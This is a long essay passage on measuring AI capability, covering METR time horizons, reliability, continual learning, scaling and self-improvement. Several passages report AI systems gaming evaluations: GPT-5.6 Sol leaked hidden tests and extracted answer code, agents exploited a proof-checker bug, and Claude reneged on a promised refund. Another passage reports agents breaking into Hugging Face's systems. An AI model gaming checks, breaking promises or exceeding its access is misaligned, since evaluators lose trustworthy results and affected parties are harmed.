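where *t* is the time a person needs, *T*₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer.

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent could run for a week and still fail at something that takes a person ten minutes. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

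METR's newest results came out on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

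The update also included work that requires judgement, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Long tasks are scarce because someone has to do them to measure how long they take. Five attempts at a 40-hour task by professionals who charge $100 an hour cost $20,000, and a failed attempt doesn't provide a completion time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times.

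The shortage makes the results very uncertain, because finding the point where an agent succeeds half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours, a short working day, to 66 hours, more than a working week.

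When METR began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when an agent exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness, though it thinks a harness's prompts can affect the rate.

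Suppose an agent attempts 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if examiners discard those runs. So whether these tasks lie within its 50% horizon can depend on the scoring rule alone. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the agent could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It still seems the right rule for unattended work, because the system has to do the job it was given without supervision.

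### Tidy tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to be very informative. None involves other agents and very few have a penalty for mistakes, as METR acknowledges. A programmer who breaks something in a test environment can usually try again, but one who deletes a customer's records may not be able to.

AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded alone at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This is rapid progress since March, when the figures were 23% and 13%, but the agents still failed at most tasks of either length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished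 models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures of this kind to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark trends would predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the area may be up to ten times faster. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve, so the companies' monthly figures may not be comparable.

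*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Together, these results suggest that a week-long horizon on software tasks is a real achievement but doesn't carry over to most jobs.

### A constant chance of failure

It isn't obvious why longer tasks should be harder at all, since a 16-hour task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. To finish, it has to get through every one of those minutes, so the probabilities multiply and

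success(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon, which has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, has a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour one.

The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *p* as *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5. For an agent that completes 16-hour tasks (two days' work) half the time, the horizon is about 5.2 hours at 80% success. If trusting the agent means accepting only one failure in a hundred attempts, it can be trusted with tasks of about 14 minutes.

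METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Naam gives 4 hours), which is shorter than the model predicts. Sixteen hours is only a lower bound for its 50% horizon, and a higher value would make the prediction even less accurate.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the chance of failing per minute falls as a task continues. Hamilton's version can be written with one extra number, *k*:

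success(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If *k* is below 1, failures become rarer over time. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both versions to a 16-hour horizon.

| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |
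| Claude Mythos Preview, as METR measured it | 3.1 hours | Not measured |

With a falling rate, the measured 3.1 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 20 hours, which is compatible with "at least 16". The 99% column is much less certain. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, and the data don't show which is right. Most employers would want something like 99% reliability for routine work, but the length of task the best agents can do that reliably is uncertain by a factor of at least 20.

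OpenAI's figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate. Its longer tasks take about twice as long as its shorter ones, so at a constant rate, the 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would be squared, falling to about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reported 35%.

One explanation for the falling rate is that agents recover from some of their mistakes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Another explanation is that agents fail early at tasks they can't do, so the tasks still in progress later tend to be easier ones. METR found something like this with GPT-5. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

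When a system runs continuously, trying again helps with failures caused by bad luck, but not with tasks it always fails. For those, it needs to recognise that it is stuck and ask somebody for help.

### Time between unrepaired failures

A year has 8,760 hours, or about 550 horizons of 16 hours each. If a year's work were one long task that any failure would ruin, the constant-rate model would put the chance of success at about 1 in 10¹⁶⁵. With *k* = 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 17 trillion, and with the human value of 0.37 it is about 1 in 1,300. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. They also equate an hour of running with an hour of human work, although a fast agent would do several hours' worth in that time.

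People don't work for a year without mistakes either. A shopkeeper in business for twenty years has ordered the wrong stock, undercharged customers and trusted bad suppliers, but she corrected most of these mistakes before they ruined her. Continuous work depends much more on noticing and correcting errors than on avoiding them.

Suppose that someone or something repairs a fraction *r* of failures before they do lasting damage. Then

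time between unrepaired failures = time between failures / (1 − *r*).

Under the constant-rate model, an even chance of getting through the year would require repairing all but one in 550 failures, so *r* would have to be about 99.8%. Alternatively, developers could make failures 550 times rarer. That would take about nine doublings of the time horizon, or three years at one doubling every four months, if the trend continued and applied to the work in question. Developers can also combine the two. If checks caught 90% of failures, the failure rate would only have to fall by a factor of 55.

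Time between unrepaired failures is therefore a better measure of persistence than the time horizon. It is a system's total running time divided by the number of failures still uncorrected after a stated period, such as a day. Examiners need to define failure in advance. They should also count repairs by people separately, because a system with only two unrepaired failures in a year is not working unattended if its owner had to repair it 300 times.

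Testing this measure takes a lot of running time. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, examiners need about three years of running without an unrepaired failure to be 95% confident that the average time between such failures is at least a year. They could get those three years by running 36 copies for a month each, but a month-long run can't reveal a problem that takes eight months to appear, such as a file of notes that slowly fills with contradictions. To show that a system can run for a year, examiners need to run at least some copies for that long.

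### Shops, compilers and other long trials

Most published trials of long-running agents are demonstrations. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building a workplace chat app. This shows that such a run is possible but not how often one fails, which a customer would want to know.

A more informative example is from February 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. Whenever a session ended, a simple loop started a new one that continued from the files and test results, so no single agent worked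 for the full two weeks. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini spent much of his own effort on tests to catch this. The tests and restarts, both forms of repair, kept the project going.

By late 2026 Genewein and colleagues could also cite a project that used AI to translate Bun, a 500,000-line tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In both projects, a test suite let a computer check much of the work, a great advantage that a shop doesn't offer.

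In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with late deliveries and complaints. Its score is the money in the bank at the end. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, up from the previous best of about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

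The score also left out failures that were never repaired. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Because the score was a bank balance, the money saved counted as a small success. A count of unrepaired failures would have included the unpaid refund.

Real customers are harder to deal with. In spring 2025, an earlier Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It had web search, a notebook, control of the prices and people to restock the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and once claimed that it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models and stricter procedures, but when Wall Street Journal reporters tried a version in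 late 2025, they talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. These models are old now, so the losses are weak evidence about today's models, but the trials do show that a shop can fail while its software runs normally.

Total running time doesn't show persistence, because it combines the hours of agents working in parallel. The article in Russian reports that the total running time of OpenAI's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per day. But by mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and four agents working two hours each also add up to a working day.

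### Why learning something new can erase something old

An employee who has run a shop for a year knows things she didn't know on her first day. Most AI systems don't learn this way. A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally keep the weights fixed while people use the model. Hendrycks and colleagues were measuring this gap when they gave GPT-5 zero points out of ten for long-term memory storage.

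The usual substitute is for the harness to save notes as the model works and later add the relevant ones to the text that the model reads. This works fairly well for facts, such as a customer's nut allergy, provided the harness finds the right note when it's needed. It works less well for skills, just as someone who has never played the violin won't play it well after reading a page of instructions, however good.

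Training the model again can change its skills, but may damage the ones it already has. For example, suppose a very small model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and calculates *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input). It has learned to answer 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0, using *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Now we want it to answer 3 when both inputs are 1.

The model currently answers 1, which is too low. Training adjusts each weight according to how much that weight affects the error. Here both weights affect it equally, so both rise by the same amount until *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The model now gets the new question right, but it answers 2 when given the old question again.

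With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the model would have answered both questions correctly. Training didn't find those weights because the new example contained no information about the old one. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, when they taught a small network one set of addition facts and then another, and found that learning the second set made the network forget the first. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

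One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which would lead our small model to *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. It requires developers to keep the old examples and pay to train on them again, and they may not be allowed to keep a customer's data. Another is to protect the weights that matter most to old skills. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did this by adding a penalty to training:

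total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)².

Here *w*ᵢ* is the old value of a weight, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In our example the old question doesn't use *b*, so the penalty holds *a* in place and lets *b* rise to 2. But in real models most weights contribute to many skills, so protecting all of those weights leaves little capacity to learn new skills.

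*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) describes a method that shows a model an example of the desired behaviour, then trains the same model to behave that way without the example. Because the model learns from its own answers, its weights don't have to change as much as they would if it copied someone else's. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is progress, but an experiment with a few skills doesn't show that the method would prevent forgetting over years of varied work, where nobody knows in advance which old skills to check.

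A developer who claims continual learning should therefore test a system twice, once when it starts work and again months later, on both what it was supposed to learn and what it could already do. (Copies that learn in different places also stop being identical, which complicates plans to run many of them.)

### Permission to stop

Developers don't want a system that nobody can switch off. OpenAI says in its November 2026 update that the industry will have to solve new problems to maintain human oversight as AI speeds up research. Its own safety and alignment work, measured in documented working weeks, grew by 77% between January and September. Growth picked up after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Persistence through obstacles is useful, but an agent also has to stop when the obstacle is a rule it should obey.

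"Persistent" should mean that a system can continue for as long as the people responsible for it allow. It should save its work, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and be able to resume later. Examiners shouldn't count such a stop as a failure. If they did, a developer could raise a system's score by making it harder to interrupt.

Continual learning makes stopping a system more complicated, because switching it off doesn't remove what it has learned. If an agent has picked up a bad habit over six months, it will still have the habit when someone turns it back on. Its owners need earlier copies of its weights and notes to restore, and some way to tell when the habit began.

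## What it means for intelligence to scale

A chess program plays better with an hour per move than with a second. Its ability scales with time, and developers hope that superintelligence will scale in a similar way across nearly everything. But "it scales" can mean any of four things:

1. More resources always help.
2. They help at a steady rate.
3. Nobody knows of a ceiling.
4. There is no ceiling.

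The first claim doesn't imply the last. For example, if *h* hours of revision earn a student 100 × *h*/(*h* + 10) marks on an exam, every extra hour helps, but she will never score more than 100. The third and fourth claims differ because a ceiling can exist before anyone discovers it. Telegraph engineers in 1850 knew of no limit to how fast a signal could travel, but the speed of light already limited their signals.

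The resources are mainly computing power, data, time and money. A developer can use them to train a larger model, let a model reason for longer on each question, run more copies of it, or have AI research how to build better AI.

### Larger training runs

The best evidence for scaling comes from training. When researchers train similar models of different sizes, the models' errors in predicting text tend to fall along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is

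loss = floor + *a* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the computing power used in training. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI wants to use for its limits. The table uses made-up values, with a floor of 1.7, *a* = 1 and α = 0.1.

| Computing power | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
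| 1 million | 0.25 | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 1.83 | 6.2 |

Each thousandfold increase in computing power halves the gap between a language model's loss and the lowest loss it can reach, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.5. The loss can't fall further because some of what people write is unpredictable. This minimum doesn't limit how intelligent a model can become. Most words in a mathematics paper are easy to guess, so a model that learned to predict the few difficult steps in the proofs might reduce its average loss only slightly.

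Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws have predicted the performance of much larger models in the same family remarkably well, though they have failed in other settings. The predictions also depend on developers using resources sensibly. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained on too little data. High-quality text may run out later this decade, and repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse.

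So more resources don't always help. One could argue that they never hurt, because a sensible system can leave useless resources idle, but that wouldn't justify spending billions of dollars on a data centre.

### Altman's logarithm

In February 2025 Altman made a stronger claim about the rate. He wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". As a formula, this is

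intelligence = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(resources).

Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, *b*. Going from $1 million to $10 million therefore adds as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, although the first step costs $9 million and the second $9 billion.

Altman added that developers can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains, because the scaling laws are accurate over many orders of magnitude. That accuracy is good evidence about the range people have tested, but not about arbitrary amounts. Scaling laws predict loss, and the loss in the table levels off, while a logarithm rises without limit. The two curves look similar over a short range, so we can't tell from a good fit so far which one intelligence follows.

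Altman argues that exponentially rising investment makes sense even if intelligence grows only logarithmically with it, because the economic value of each additional step in intelligence grows so fast. That may be right, but it is a claim about what people will pay for intelligence, and his essay includes no measurements to support it.

### What another 100 points would take

To put numbers into Altman's formula, we need a measure of resources and a measure of intelligence. For resources, researchers often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need only a third as much computing power for the same result. Together these give

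1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

For intelligence, Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In December 2025 Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the growth of the index at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 13 to 18. At a round 15 points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute goes with 15 points, so another 100 points would need

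10^(100/15) ≈ 4.6 million

times the effective compute, or about five million. A hundred points is roughly four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach almost the same slope by a different route. They compare the index scores of models with the computing power used to train them, and find about 6.5 points for each factor of 2.7, which is also 15 points per tenfold.

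The figure of five million is less certain than this agreement suggests. The ends of Epoch's interval give about 50 million and 360,000. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would make effective compute grow 22.5-fold a year and raise the requirement to about a billion. It would still take about six years and eight months, because the time depends only on how fast the index rises.

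It also depends on the trends continuing. Over that period, spending on hardware would have to grow about 450-fold. A company that now spends $10 billion a year would be spending $4.5 trillion, close to Germany's annual output. If spending stayed flat while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, the 100 points would take about ten years.

Progress has been steady only over certain periods and on certain tasks. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models that don't do this improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a 100-point gain would take nearly 17 years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar speed-up on three of four measures, but all three rely heavily on mathematics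 and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no sign of acceleration.

### Are index points equal units of ability?

The calculation above also assumes that every index point represents the same amount of ability. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius based his temperature scale on the freezing and boiling of water. The size of a point is therefore arbitrary, which is not a problem as long as every point represents an equal difference in ability.

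Equal gains on an index of this kind are equal in one technical sense, because the index assumes that a given rise in ability always multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. Suppose a gain of 10 index points triples the odds on a question that a model gets right half the time. Three such gains would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, then to about 96%. The returns seem to diminish rapidly when measured by success rate, which rises 25 percentage points in the first step and only about 6 in the last, but a hospital that counts failures would see the first step halve them and the last cut them by nearly two thirds.

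Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the index, so each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7. On that scale, a steady gain of 15 points a year becomes very fast exponential growth, even though the models and the questions they answer are the same. METR's time horizons double every few months, so their logarithm rises in a roughly straight line. Altman's claim that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of resources therefore depends partly on how intelligence is measured.

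Measuring a score 100 points above today's would also require new questions, too difficult for any current system. Until somebody writes those questions and a system answers them, nobody can say which abilities correspond to that score.

### Longer reasoning on each question

More time to think helps with some questions and not with others. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper will do better with ten minutes than with ten seconds, but someone who has never heard the name of Mongolia's capital still won't know it after a week of thinking.

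Genewein and colleagues write that today's models have fairly limited room to improve by using more computing power per question, and that their performance levels off relatively quickly. That limit applies to a particular model, and the next model may have a higher one. Chess programs became superhuman largely by getting better at choosing which moves to examine, since even a very fast computer can't examine every possible continuation.

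Long reasoning can also make the next model better. DeepMind's AlphaZero searched for good moves during its practice games and then trained on what it found, so that later searches started from better guesses. Similarly, a language model can spend an hour on a problem, and its developers can train the next version on the answer. They need a way to check the answer, though, and a computer program is much easier to check than a business plan.

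### Why copies are not the same as a better mind

Faster chips produce what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, many copies working together produce collective superintelligence, and better training may produce quality superintelligence. Adding copies is the most predictable route, because a developer who has one good system needs only more computers. Running copies is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

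What copies can achieve depends on how well the work divides. If a fraction *p* of a project divides perfectly among *n* copies and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

When 90% of the work can be divided among copies, a thousand copies finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million finish just under ten times as fast. Coordination also takes time. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form 499,500. AI systems can exchange information much faster than people, and Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who can talk to every employee. That would reduce the time spent on coordination, but it wouldn't help with a step that can't start until the previous one has finished.

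Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time, no better than a single adviser, if they are identical copies that all go wrong on the same questions. Copies of a language model fall somewhere in between, because chance affects their answers but they share everything they learned in training.

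In experiments, teams of AI agents have done better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal research tests. But these teams processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed most of the variation in results on a related test to the amount of text processed. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of team. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

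Fast communication between agents spreads bad ideas as well as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

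The hardest question is whether enough copies of an AI could make up for a lack of quality. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on just as much text, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would arrive at general relativity, and a million copies trained on the same text might not do much better. Yet humans who started with that science did eventually reach general relativity, over more than two centuries, by doing experiments and inventing new concepts such as the electromagnetic field. If copies can do that too, a collective could eventually achieve what would otherwise require a better mind, but if not, adding copies will mostly produce more of the work that AI can already do.

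### AI that improves AI

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold each year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

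Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. In simplified form it is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year, and *c* to be 6.5. So *e* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each index point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

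The best available estimate is that each index point raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when estimates of the benefit were inconclusive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. The three factors then multiply to about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of roughly 2.3%. On these numbers, AI more than doubles the long-run effect of outside effort but can't replace it.

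Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling would mean only about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. So the conclusion that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way could be wrong even if the true values are within the range of published estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

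The laboratories' own measures of AI's contribution to their work have all risen. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. These figures show that AI does a growing amount of the work, but an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in progress.

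More AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion. Throughout a whole series of systems, each one has to help build a new one that needs less work to achieve a similar gain, or that gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Faster releases aren't enough, because progress can speed up even while each gain takes more work, if enough additional workers join in.

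A large acceleration should also make the capability index rise faster. Epoch still describes the rise since September 2024 as a straight line, at least for models released up to the summer of 2026. This is only weak evidence against an acceleration, because individual scores are uncertain by about three points either way and AI's help may so far have been offset by research getting harder.

The feedback could also run into bottlenecks. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. The computing power needed for experiments may be another bottleneck. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so a thousand new AI researchers might spend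 much of their time waiting for the same chips.

Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* stands for the quality of the algorithms and *T* for training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Brilliant AI researchers in this world would have to wait for somebody to build more data centres.

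Even if AI can repeatedly improve its own algorithms, this might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first on narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Progress on those tasks may be enough to keep improving the algorithms without making the system better at, say, running a school.

### How far away the ceilings are

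Nobody has found a point at which AI progress must stop, and Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely to level off near human ability, at least for groups of AI systems. This supports the claim that there is no *known* ceiling. The claim that there is none at all is almost certainly false if intelligence depends on computing power. (The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum by definition, namely the score of AIXI.)

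One physical limit on computing is the energy needed to erase information. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An AI chip today uses very roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times more, although an operation can erase many bits. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has built a useful one.

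Suppose a developer has a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²¹ in total. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures a second at room temperature. If each operation needed only one erasure, the developer could still multiply its computing power by 6 × 10¹⁶, which is nearly 17 tenfold increases. At 15 index points per tenfold increase, hardware running on the Earth's sunlight would add only about 250 points even if Altman's logarithm held over that whole range, though that is quite possibly enough for superintelligence.

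Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics and relativity to derive a limit on computing speed of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. This is so far beyond any existing machine that engineers can ignore it. The speed of light limits computers much sooner. A signal needs at least 42 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, during which a 3-gigahertz processor goes through more than 120 million cycles. The parts of a planet-sized computer would therefore have to do most of their processing separately, so a mind that keeps growing eventually becomes a collective, regardless of how it was designed.

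Mathematics also sets limits. For some problems, the only method sure to work takes twice as long with each added item. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues say that no superintelligence will be able to play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching far too many positions.

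But we can infer little from limits like these about where progress will stop in practice. Perfect chess is out of reach, yet programs that approximate it beat every human player. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is famously hard, and trying every route is hopeless for even a few dozen. In 2006, however, mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none is shorter, by using cleverer methods and relying on the structure of that problem. The theoretical limits are mostly about the worst case. Genewein and colleagues add that, for many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding it and running it.

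The human brain also shows how much intelligence is possible far below the physical limits, since it weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. We can't infer from it whether curing ageing would take ten times as much intelligence or ten billion times as much, or whether anyone will pay for it. Shortages of money, electricity, chips and good data will probably stop developers long before they reach Landauer's or Bremermann's limit.

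A goal that includes scalable intelligence can be limited to a finite range of spending. For example, a developer could promise that, on a published set of tasks, each tenfold increase in computing cost between $1 and $10,000 per attempt will cut its system's failures by at least a quarter. Examiners could check this by running the same tasks at five levels of spending. They would have to run them again at $100,000 to find out what happens at that level.

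## Whether one system can have all three capabilities

If general knowledge, persistent operation and scalable intelligence are all read as unlimited, no system can have all three, just as no square can have three sides. On more modest readings, one system can have all three, but improving one usually means giving up some of another, much as making a car faster or roomier usually makes it more expensive.

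### Every question, at once, with unlimited thought

If the three capabilities have no limits, a machine with all of them would be able to answer every question, answer whenever asked, and keep improving its answers the longer it thinks. These capabilities conflict even if there is only one question. If more thought always improves the answer, any answer the machine gives at noon is worse than the one it would have given at one o'clock, so it can give the question unlimited thought only if it never gives a final answer.

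A defender could let the machine give a provisional answer immediately and keep revising it. This works even for an endless list of questions. The machine works on question 1 on the first day, divides its time between questions 1 and 2 on the second, between questions 1, 2 and 3 on the third, and so on. The total time spent on each question then grows without limit.

But "eventually" is a long time. After a million days, or about 2,700 years, question 1 has had roughly 14 days of thought. Question 1,000,000 has had less than a tenth of a second, and every later question has had none. The schedule also needs more and more memory, which a finite machine doesn't have. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2*ᵐ* different states. If it works alone on a question, with no new information and no randomness, it must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then go round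 in circles, so further thought adds nothing. (For 300 bits, 2*ᵐ* is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no engineer needs to worry about this.)

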